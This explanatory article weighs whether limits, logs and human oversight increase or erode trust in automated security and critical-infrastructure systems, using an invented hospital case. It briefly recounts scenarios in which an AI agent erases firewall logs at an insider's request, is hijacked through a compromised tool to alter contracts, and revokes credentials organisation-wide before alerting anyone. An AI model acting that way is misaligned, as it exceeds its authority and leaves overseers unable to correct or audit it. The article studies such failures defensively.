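# Does bounded, auditable automation increase or erode trust in critical systems?

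## What bounded, auditable automation and trust mean

Bounded, auditable automation is software that acts on its own within limits people set beforehand and leaves a record from which someone else can reconstruct what it did, on whose authority and on what evidence. Operators use it in critical systems, such as power grids, communication networks, aircraft and hospitals, whose failure can endanger people or interrupt an essential service. Supporters argue that limits and records give people good grounds to trust software that acts faster than they can. Critics reply that they can also lead people to trust the software more than it deserves. The two sides often mean different things by "trust", so the terms need defining first, which is easiest with a single case.

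### A hospital cuts off a computer

A hypothetical hospital has a security operations centre, a team that monitors security alerts and responds to attacks. Such teams receive far more alerts than they can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. The hospital has therefore bought software that can disconnect a suspect computer from the network without waiting for human approval.

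At two in the morning, a desktop on a hospital ward starts encrypting files on a shared drive. Ransomware, the malicious software that attackers use to lock an organisation's data and demand payment, behaves this way. The hospital's security software disconnects the desktop within seconds. If this was an attack, it can no longer spread from that desktop to the rest of the hospital. But some backup tools also encrypt files, and if one of them was running, the hospital has gained nothing and a nurse who was reading a patient's blood results on that desktop can no longer see them.

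The hospital is invented, but its software closely resembles a real product. In May 2026 Microsoft was previewing automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organisations' computers. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, the feature is aimed at end-user workstations, acts only within the scope of one incident, and lifts the isolation after a defined time.

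The invented hospital sets five limits. The first is a list of the machines the software may act on: desktops and laptops in offices and on ordinary wards. The list excludes servers, everything in the operating theatres, and the computers that run scanners, infusion pumps and laboratory analysers.

The software may also disconnect only one machine per action. If an alert lists forty computers, each disconnection needs its own evidence and gets its own entry in the record.

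The software is also limited to five disconnections an hour, after which it stops and pages an analyst. The cap guards against a faulty detection rule, because a rule that is wrong about one computer is usually wrong about every computer like it. The damage is greater in a larger organisation. According to Microsoft's promotional page *How the National Health Service Uses AI & Automation to Protect Millions*, NHS England's national security team defends 1,000 hospitals and 2.5 million devices. Without the cap, a faulty rule that caught one device in a thousand would take 2,500 of them off the network.

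The fourth limit is that the step can be undone. A disconnection ends after four hours unless an analyst extends it, and an analyst can end it sooner. Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests Automatic Device Isolation in Defender for Endpoint* explains that in Microsoft's version the computer loses most of its connections but keeps its link to the security service, so the team can keep examining it remotely. Reconnecting restores the computer, but it does not make up for the half hour the nurse spent without results, and calling the step reversible can easily hide this difference.

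The last element is the power to stop the automation. Any analyst on duty can release one machine, and the shift leader can switch the whole function off. The nurse can do neither and has to telephone. An analyst cannot tell from a security console what the ward was using that desktop for. This is presumably one reason why the incident teams described in NHS England's *Cyber Security Operations Centre* include clinical leads and the affected organisation as well as security specialists.

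Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls such a set of limits a pre-authorised action envelope. A named, accountable person decides in advance which class of actions the software may take at its own speed and within what bounds. The software needs approval for any action outside the envelope, and if there is no time to get approval, it cannot take that action. Only a person may change the envelope in Ghanem's scheme.

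### What the record has to hold

Limits make the automation bounded, and the record makes it auditable. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) set a fairly high standard for auditability. Their standard requires that an auditor be able to reconstruct actions, decisions, failures and design choices, and assign each to a responsible person or component. For AI agents (software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools), they ask for traceable tool use, logs that reveal tampering, dated versions of the policies in force, and a documented way for people to override the system.

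For the ward desktop, a record that met this standard would hold:

- the time, the machine and the ward;
- the alert, with the program and the files that triggered it;
- the version of the detection rule and of the five limits as they stood that night;
- the fact that the software acted without asking, and the name of the person who had authorised it to do so;
- whether the disconnection worked, when it ended and who ended it;
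- what the analysts later concluded, in this case that the program was a backup tool.

Commercial logs cover part of this. *Microsoft Defender Now Automatically Isolates Compromised Devices to Stop Ransomware Spread*, a Cyber Security News article, describes Microsoft's log as including whether each isolation succeeded, what initiated it and who or what made the decision. To judge whether the decision was a good one, an auditor also needs the evidence and, most importantly, the analysts' later conclusion. Without that conclusion, a hospital cannot tell how many of its disconnections were mistakes.

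### From advice to full autonomy

The same software could run in several ways, and people who argue about "automation" often have different ones in mind. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way of sorting them. It divides a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different degree. In the hospital, software has long done the gathering and most of the analysis, and the controversy is about letting it choose actions and carry them out. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an analyst who used to disconnect computers now has the different job of reviewing disconnections.

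Ghanem takes the two disputed functions, choosing and acting, and grades them in five levels. The last column applies them to the hospital.

| Level | Who does what | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts; the machine may supply information | An analyst reads the logs and disconnects the desktop |
| L1, advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts | The software recommends disconnection; the analyst does it, or doesn't |
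| L2, approved autonomy | The machine prepares the action and carries it out once a person approves that action | The analyst gets a request for this desktop and approves or refuses |
| L3, bounded autonomy | The machine acts within the envelope; a person can veto or halt, and audits a sample afterwards | The software disconnects the desktop; the analyst can release it |
| L4, full autonomy | The machine acts; people learn of it afterwards or not at all | The software disconnects the desktop and the morning shift finds out |

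The human role changes in kind between L2 and L3. At L2 a person is *in the loop* and approves each action. At L3 a person is *on the loop* and supervises a range of actions that someone has already authorised. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of these roles the term means. In software, moving from L2 to L3 can take only a change of setting. Check Point's documentation page *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a setting that lets an administrator choose whether isolation happens automatically or waits for approval.

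This is a large change for the people involved. An analyst in the loop decides about one desktop at a time, with the evidence on the screen, while the person who draws up an envelope decides about every desktop of that type for months ahead, before any of the evidence exists. The hospital made its real decision about the nurse's computer in a meeting, perhaps the previous spring, and the analyst on duty can only correct it.

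Ghanem proposes five criteria for how far up the scale an action may go: how bad a mistake would be, whether and how quickly someone can undo it, how long a competent reviewer needs compared with the time available, whether there is an independent check on the machine's judgement, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. He allows L3 for cutting off a working computer if automatic restoration exists and has been tested, and L2 otherwise. The hospital's four-hour expiry therefore qualifies the action for L3 only if the hospital has tested it. His criteria appear to rule out L4 for this action, because L4 requires low exposure to adversaries and the alerts come from a machine that an attacker may already control.

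Ghanem presents this scheme as a proposal. He reports no experiment, leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each organisation, and says that systems with physical effects, where undoing a step is often impossible, would need separate treatment of consequences. Hospitals are hard to place on either side of that division. Mohsin and colleagues also have five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, but they attach a threshold of trust for each task, so their scheme needs a clear definition of trust.

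### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most research on the subject uses the account in Lee and See's (2004) review of studies of trust between people and trust in machines. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The analyst would not need trust if she could fully check every disconnection before it took effect, or if she had nothing to lose from a mistake.

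Reliance, in contrast, is the behaviour of letting the system do the task. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances permit. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all interfere, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

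Trust and reliance can each exist without the other. Suppose a night analyst has watched the software wrongly disconnect three computers this week and thinks poorly of it, but leaves it on because she is alone with hundreds of open alerts. She relies on the software without trusting it, so anyone who took its settings as evidence of her trust would be wrong.

People can trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation and intend to use it but run out of time to engage it, and others for whom switching it on takes more effort than it is worth. In the hospital, an analyst who thinks highly of the software may still disconnect an operating-theatre computer by hand because that machine is not on the list. Lee and See also cite an experimental finding that people were more likely to neglect automated aids than human ones, even though they reported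 preferring the automated ones.

Trustworthiness, the third concept, is how reliable and safe the software actually is, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Al-Refai and colleagues treat it as an engineering property, the degree to which a system can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to disturbances while staying within acceptable bounds. An engineer could in principle measure that without interviewing any analysts. A questionnaire about confidence in the software measures trust, and a count of how often analysts leave it switched on measures reliance. Neither is evidence of trustworthiness, although people often cite both as if they were.

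### When trust fits the system

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They add two finer measures that are especially useful for bounded systems.

One is resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust varies with the quality of the automation. If analysts feel much the same about a detector that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time, their resolution is poor, even if their trust is about right for one of the two. The other is specificity. People can trust a whole system or one of its functions (functional specificity), and their trust can follow changes in the system from moment to moment or only over the long run (temporal specificity). An analyst with specific trust would rate the software highly on office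 laptops and lower on a research group's unusual machines, and would withhold judgement for a while after an update to the detection rules.

Because of functional specificity, trusting a bounded system can mean more than one thing. The analyst might trust the software to pick the right computer, or she might trust it never to disconnect more than five in an hour. The first expectation depends on evidence that the detector is accurate, and the second on evidence that the cap is sound. She could reasonably doubt the detector and still trust the software because it can't do much harm, but then her trust is in the limits.

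Such trust may not carry over when the limits change. Lee and See describe research in which people worked together under binding contracts and their trust dropped substantially once the contracts were gone. They suggest that similar effects may occur with automation. They add that rules can raise people's expectations in normal operation and lower them in abnormal situations. If that holds for the hospital, a good year under a cap of five is limited evidence of how staff would regard the software with a cap of fifty.

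Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They report that trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on one. The record of past disconnections bears on performance, while the published list of limits bears on process and purpose. Staff can read that list before the software has done anything. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, operators who received a written description of an automatic system's purpose had a high level of faith in it before they had any experience with it. A well-written policy document might give staff similar faith in the hospital's software, whether or not the software deserves it.

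### Misuse and disuse

Poorly matched trust becomes harmful when people act on it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied the usual names for how this happens. *Misuse* is overreliance, in which people depend on automation when they should not, and so fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Later experiments have examined when long use leads to overreliance. *Disuse* is failing to use automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected the automatic controllers.

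False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, that is, how rare the thing is that the alarm looks for. Some illustrative numbers show how strong the effect can be. Let the hospital have 5,000 desktops, one of them compromised on a given day. Let the detector catch 99 per cent of compromised machines and wrongly flag one clean machine in a thousand. The chance that a flagged machine is really compromised is then

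$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 4999} \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. The detector sounds excellent on paper, and yet analysts will find that five disconnections out of six hit innocent computers. Many of them will want to switch it off.

Whether switching the software off counts as disuse depends on how the harm from false alarms compares with the harm from the attacks it would stop. Five interrupted desktops a day may be acceptable if the software prevents one ransomware attack, in which case switching it off is a mistake. On a ward where each interruption delays treatment, switching it off may be right. An operator can therefore be correct that the detector is inaccurate and still make the wrong decision about using it. The limits on the automation also matter, because a false alarm does less harm when the machine comes back in ten minutes.

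Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, *abuse*, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people around it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. An example would be a hospital that switched on automatic disconnection and gave the night analyst the phone calls from the wards, with no extra staff. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the operator may not be at fault for either.

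### Whose trust

The analyst is only one of the people whose trust matters. Lee and See distinguish trust in a specific agent from trust in institutions, and cite research that found no reliable relationship between the two. Trust in a supervisor and trust in an organisation, for instance, depend on qualitatively different factors. What reassures one party to the hospital's arrangement may therefore not reassure the others.

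Operators see the software at work every night and learn directly how it behaves. The organisation is represented by the manager whom Ghanem calls the accountable owner, who sees monthly counts and perhaps an audit, and answers for the outcome. A regulator may never see the software run. It receives documents, so its trust depends largely on the hospital's account of itself, which is why the governance frameworks that Al-Refai and colleagues survey ask for evidence of oversight and monitoring. Patients do not see the software, and most do not know that it exists. They rely on it without having chosen to, and any trust they have is in the hospital. Lee and See make a similar point about engineers, whom people trust because of the training and regulation behind the role, regardless of the individual.

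The same events can increase one of these kinds of trust and reduce another. A complete log of the week's three mistaken disconnections might persuade a regulator that the hospital has the problem under control, while the analyst who took the calls from the wards could end up trusting the software less. The claim that automation increased trust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose trust, and in what.

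It also leaves open whether the increase was deserved. If the hospital adds its cap of five an hour without telling anyone on the wards, the software becomes safer but nurses' trust doesn't change. If it instead adds an attractive screen of past actions that no one ever examines, trust may well rise even though the software is no safer. Researchers who only asked staff how they felt would count the second change as the success.

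Whether bounded, auditable automation increases or erodes trust is two questions. The first is whether the design makes people trust the system more, which surveys and observation can answer for each group separately. The second is whether it raises warranted trust, meaning the trust that the system's actual reliability and safety justify, and brings people's trust into line with it. Answering the second question also requires measuring the system's reliability and safety.

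## The case that limits and records build trust

Supporters of bounded, auditable automation argue that limits cap the harm a mistake can do and make the software predictable enough for people to plan around. They also argue that records let others check what the software did, and that a history that passes these checks justifies giving it wider authority.

Several government cyber agencies hold this view. In 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and signals. In May 2026, six agencies published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which covers AI agents built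 on large language models. Researchers have developed similar advice into detailed schemes, and the European Union has put parts of it into law.

### A smaller loss lowers the bar

Whether to hand a task to software depends on how often it is right and on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose that a correct action is worth B, a wrong one costs L, and having a person do the work is worth M, counting that person's delays and errors. If the software is right with probability p, handing over is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. That beats manual work when

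$$p > \frac{M + L}{B + L}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold that the software's accuracy has to exceed. Suppose B is 10 and M is 4, in whatever unit the invented hospital uses to compare a stopped attack with an interrupted ward. If the software could disconnect any machine for any length of time, a mistake might do 100 units of harm, and the threshold would be 104/110, or about 95 per cent. If the list of permitted machines and the four-hour expiry cut that harm to 10, the threshold would fall to 14/20, or 70 per cent.

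A detector that is right 80 per cent of the time passes the test only with the limits in place. Limits can therefore justify relying on software without making it more accurate, so this part of the case does not depend on optimism about AI.

The limits also make the software less useful. If ransomware reaches forty desktops within the hour, the software stops after five, and it can't act on the servers at all. If the limits halve the value of a correct action to 5, the threshold rises back to 14/15, about 93 per cent, and the hospital has gained very little.

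| | Correct action (B) | Mistake (L) | Manual work (M) | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | 100 | 4 | 95% |
| Limits that cut only the loss | 10 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| Limits that also halve the benefit | 5 | 10 | 4 | 93% |

Even if mistakes did no harm, the required accuracy could not fall below M/B, which is 40 per cent when B is 10 and 80 per cent when B is 5. If B is no larger than M, automation is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy, and the hospital should keep the work manual.

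The same arithmetic can justify automatic action by software that is usually wrong. Only about one in six of the earlier detector's alarms was genuine. Suppose that stopping a real attack at once is worth 100, while leaving the alarms to an analyst, who gets to them an hour later, is worth 10 per alarm. If each mistaken disconnection subtracts 20, automatic disconnection is better only when more than 25 per cent of alarms are genuine, and the detector is below that threshold. If the desktop is back online within minutes and a mistake subtracts only 5, the threshold drops to about 14 per cent and the detector is above it.

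Averages can hide a rare disaster, which matters a great deal in a critical system. The hospital's hourly cap helps because it bounds the total loss as well as the average loss. This argument assumes that the limits hold, and in some incidents they have failed.

Much of the agencies' advice amounts to reducing L. CISA and its partners tell operators to restrict AI's active control of physical equipment when no person is in the loop, and to keep the ability to switch back to conventional automation or manual control. They think large language models almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for that equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, giving them only the privileges each task needs, and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action.

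One of their examples shows how an agent's privileges affect the loss it can cause. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices to install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If it had write access only to the programs being patched, the same request would have caused the organisation no loss.

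The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also prioritizes reversibility and containment over efficiency, which means accepting a smaller B to get a smaller L. The table's last row shows how that trade can go wrong. To avoid the trade, the agencies suggest first asking whether a repetitive task could be dropped, since that may carry less risk than giving it to an agent.

### Knowing what the software will not do

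An AI agent can respond differently to identical prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to random variation in the model and to differences in context and surroundings. Staff therefore cannot learn to predict such a system by watching it, as they might with an older machine. Limits at least let them predict what it will not do. A surgeon can plan on the hospital's software never disconnecting a desktop in the operating theatre, even though nobody knows which desktop it will disconnect next.

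For this to work, the limits have to be explicit, and the agent must be unable to change them. The agencies want "do-not-do" rules, constraints that the agent cannot override, and a default of stopping and asking a person when the situation is unclear. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a more exact way to write limits for security operations centres. They borrow an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. For security software, the domain is a set of permitted combinations of asset (A), time (T), data sensitivity (D) and response (P):

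$$\text{ODD}_{\text{sec}} \subseteq A \times T \times D \times P$$

An action that is safe during normal operation can be wrong during maintenance, so what the software is allowed to do should depend on the conditions. In Kang and colleagues' worked example, the software is allowed to isolate machines outside the production systems during normal supervised operation, but it can only give advice when its information about planned changes is missing or out of date.

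None of the hospital's five limits covers the hours when backups run, and the software mistook a backup for an attack at two in the morning. A limit on the software during those hours would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have weakened protection during every backup.

Kang and colleagues also allow exceptions. When there are strong signs of ransomware and the system's integrity has recently been checked, the automation can be temporarily allowed to isolate production machines. This recovers some of the benefit lost to strict limits. But staff have to know the exceptions as well as the rules, and an attacker who can fake the signs might be able to trigger an exception.

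Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also argue for limits, because AI systems can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but infrastructure crises bring cascades and surprises that exceed any training data. In a crisis, an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They conclude that the degree of human control should depend on the task, and they propose four modes of oversight. A system can act alone, within safety constraints, when it balances load on a power grid, because a person cannot react within milliseconds. Predictive maintenance and steady operation need only a person on the loop, while restoring service after a failure needs a person in the loop. Crises and disaster recovery call for a human in command, where people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation.

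An installation may switch between modes or use several at once. The grid example is the hardest to reconcile with the view that safety means human approval. A mistake there could spread into a blackout, but there is no time to ask for approval, so safety depends entirely on the constraints and fallbacks engineers built in beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen's case for matching modes to tasks is conceptual, and they report no data on how well operators perform in any of the four modes.

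### Records that someone else can check

Outsiders who cannot check a limit have only the organisation's word for it. CISA and its partners therefore ask operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the system its own identity in the log so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents should have no write access to the log, that a person should approve any request to delete from it, and that several independent monitors should compare agents' reports with the system logs.

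The same guidance uses a scenario to show why these precautions are needed. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent performed every action, the log entries look legitimate, which delays detection. The agencies also admit that agents' logs tend to be huge, repetitive and hard to extract anything useful from.

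Kang and colleagues try to make checking more definite by turning it into tests that a deployment passes or fails. An organisation qualifies for what they call a mitigation safe harbour if it meets seven conditions:

- it has declared the software's limits, in dated versions, with a list of forbidden actions;
- people authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a set time;
- independent testers have tried to break the system within those limits;
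- the logs reveal tampering;
- the organisation installs safety updates by the vendor's deadline;
- staff rehearse overriding the software and undoing its actions, and publish how often;
- the organisation reports incidents after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues mean this as evidence of due care, and do not propose automatic legal immunity. They also suggest a measure of how heavily an incident counts against the organisation that deployed the software:

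$$\alpha\,[\text{action outside the limits}] + \beta\,(1 - P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma\,[\text{safe-harbour condition failed}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. P_int is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time, which an auditor can estimate from response logs and drills. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. The middle term is new because it turns the claim that a human was overseeing the system into a number that can be low.

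They apply the scheme to two invented incidents. In one, an agent detects bulk file renaming on an important server, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server, which interrupts a service that customers use. The renaming was part of an approved migration. The logs were complete, staff could override in time and the rollback worked, so the deployment passes on all three. It fails on its limits, because the organisation never gave the software the migration schedule. This finding lets the organisation see what to fix and lets a regulator see who was responsible for it.

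In the other incident, a clock drifts after maintenance and one-time passwords stop working. An agent classifies the burst of failed logins as an attack, revokes credentials across the organisation, and alerts a person only afterwards. This deployment fails on human oversight as well as on its limits. Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's authority and require two people to approve any such step in future.

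These cases illustrate the supporters' point about records well, since the audit finds a specific fault in both. But Kang and colleagues assumed the facts of each incident and then applied their rules. They state that the results are illustrations and that they measured no working security centre. They leave each sector to calibrate the weights and the pass marks, such as having 95 per cent of the required evidence available.

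### How a clean record earns wider authority

Records can also show how often the software is right. Suppose analysts have checked n disconnections and found every one correct. If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

$$(1 - e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

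After 300 checked actions without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. One mistake among the 300 would raise that upper bound to about 1.6 per cent. Analysts would need 300,000 checked actions without a mistake to lower it to one in 100,000, a modest target where an error could kill someone.

Supporters want to start small because limits can lower the accuracy the software needs, and so the number of clean actions needed to show it. Without limits, the hospital's software had to be right about 95 per cent of the time, which would take 54 clean actions to show. With limits that cut only the loss, it had to be right 70 per cent of the time, which nine clean actions are enough to show. A hospital could therefore start under tight limits on little evidence, and use the actions that follow as evidence for loosening them.

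The agencies recommend this kind of progression, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls graduated autonomy. An organisation extends an agent's access and independence in phases and withdraws them after failures. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, software loses its authority to act if a rehearsal of the rollback fails, and regains it only after a successful retest.

The calculation depends on conditions staying the same, which they rarely do. If the hospital's software makes three disconnections a week, reaching 300 takes almost two years, and by then the vendor will probably have changed the detection rules many times. Each change weakens the case for counting the earlier disconnections.

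The 1 per cent bound does not apply to attackers who adapt. They look for cases that the software gets wrong, so the next 300 cases will not resemble the last 300. They can study what the software reacts to and avoid it, or imitate ransomware so that the hospital disconnects its own machines. The bound is more useful for ordinary equipment faults, which do not change in response to the defences. It also covers only mistaken actions, because a list of disconnections has no entry for an attack that the software missed.

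A clean record on office desktops is also weak evidence about servers. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) draw the strictest conclusion from this in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in running online services. They argue that authority should increase only when tests at that level of authority show successful recovery and acceptable side effects.

The proposed tests start with stored data, then move through replays of past incidents and sandbox trials to shadow mode, in which the system follows live incidents but cannot act. The last stage is a narrow, reversible trial in production. Success at one stage does not support any claim about a later one. If the evidence, the interface or the limits change materially, the system loses its approval for the stage it has reached and must qualify again.

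Few systems have got far up this ladder. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found that 14 only advised people and six could investigate but change nothing. The other two could make changes within restricted limits. Researchers had evaluated one in a user study and the other on testbeds, but neither in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. Such evidence can be gathered. Zhao and colleagues point to Narya, a system with a limited set of repair actions, whose developers ran nine experiments in production. For AI agents, though, granting wider authority on the basis of a checked history is still mostly a plan.

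### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these limits and records compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, these include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Security software like the hospital's may well fall outside this class.

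Article 14 of the Act permits fully automatic operation, but it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, the measures include operational constraints that the system cannot override and ensuring that it responds to its human operator. The people overseeing it need the competence, training and authority to do so.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help them monitor its operation and carry out monitoring after it goes on sale. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for this when people and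 AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company Bauer Group. Six months is a short time to build a track record. A system that makes three disconnections a week would log 78 in that time, and 78 without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 4 per cent.

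None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for critical infrastructure, among other uses, is 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the logging and human oversight duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It will therefore be some years before anyone can study how the duties affect safety or trust.

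### The effect on trust is an assumption

If the four steps are sound, they give people good reasons to rely on bounded, auditable software. Whether people will trust it more is a separate question. Two groups of supporters claim they will, but neither cites a study. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that designing for oversight also helps in "enhancing user trust", and that guardrails help build confidence in an agent. CISA and its partners list "Increased Trust" among the benefits of keeping a person in the loop, because they say organisations come to trust a system by involving its operators.

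The research proposals do not supply the missing evidence on trust. Kang and colleagues test whether their rules can sort invented incidents, which does not show how analysts or patients feel about the software. Sharma and Pursiainen present no data on trust.

The claims are still plausible, since limits and records are relevant to each of Lee and See's grounds for trust. A proper test would give comparable teams the same software with and without the limits and the log, then measure how much each team trusts it and how closely that trust matches the software's performance. Studies of pilots who fly with automatic collision avoidance come closer to such a test than anything the agencies cite.

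In the same guidance, CISA and its partners warn that staff may rely too much on AI, overlook safety information that the AI missed, and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They recommend training teams to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. They give no evidence on how well such training works, or on whether the trust they expect human involvement to build would make staff less inclined to check.

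## The case that limits and records weaken trust

Critics of bounded, auditable automation make two complaints that are easily confused. One is that limits and records reduce trust the system may deserve, because they expose staff to blame and make the public suspicious. The other is that a policy, a human supervisor and a log all look reassuring whether or not they work, so people trust the system more than they should. Most of the arguments behind these complaints predate AI agents and were made about chemical plants, airliners, government offices and schools, so they need some adapting before they apply to a hospital's security software.

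### The operator loses the practice

The cyber agencies warn that staff may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens, in a five-page paper about process plants and flight decks. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. They leave the operator the tasks they can't, together with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
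2. Taking over requires physical skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and a current picture of what it is doing. People keep these up by running the process.
3. The machine now runs the process, so the operator stops practising.
4. Operators have to take over when something is wrong, which is when the work needs more skill than usual.

It follows that operators are least prepared when the system most depends on them.

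Bainbridge supports this with observations of how practice affects operators. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and the output swings around the target. A skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. Some manual operators also came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone responding to an alarm has no time to do.

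Monitoring the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers traditionally made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, nobody can check those decisions as they are made. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

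The hospital's hourly cap makes the hand-over harder when an attack is large. If ransomware really has reached forty desktops at two in the morning, the software disconnects five and stops, leaving the other thirty-five to an analyst who may not have disconnected a machine by hand for months.

The best reply is Bainbridge's own list of remedies. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine can shut the process down by itself. Where a failure develops within seconds, engineers have to build a reliable automatic response. If they can't, and the failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. For slower failures, operators can run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, trainers should teach general strategies. Automation should also fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for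 a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control.

These remedies make automation more expensive, but they are not a reason to avoid it. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also cites experiments in which people managed a single control loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

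Her paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new measurements. Its central claim has held up well enough that Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for persisting ironies in three technology-dependent domains. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's essay, applies the claim to office workers who monitor AI agents. Researchers have also studied how much skill long-term users of automation lose.

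### Oversight that mainly reassures

Bainbridge's argument is about performance, but it also applies to trust when managers or regulators accept a system because a person is there to step in. Green (2021) examines this reliance on human oversight in a survey of 41 policies that require it for government algorithms.

Policies that require human oversight of algorithms depend on people catching the algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence Green reviews suggests they generally can't. A requirement that people cannot meet does nothing to improve the algorithm, but it lets an agency answer the objection that nobody is in control and adopt software it would otherwise have struggled to defend. Green concludes that such policies give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

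Even poor oversight catches some mistakes, so it would be better than nothing if the agency were going to use the software anyway. The damage comes when the promise of oversight changes the decision to adopt. The figures from the invented hospital show how much can depend on the promise. Take the detector that is right 80 per cent of the time, with no limits on it, so that a correct action is worth 10, a mistake costs 100 and manual work is worth 4. Let reviewers stop a share q of the mistakes, and assume generously that they never block a correct action and that their time is free. Automation then beats manual work when

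$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 \times (1 - q) > 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.8$$

The software is better than manual work only if the reviewers catch more than four mistakes in five. If the hospital's board assumes, without measuring, that they catch nine in ten, it will approve the software, which seems to be worth 6. If they really catch one in five, the software is worth −8, and the board would have done better to keep the work manual.

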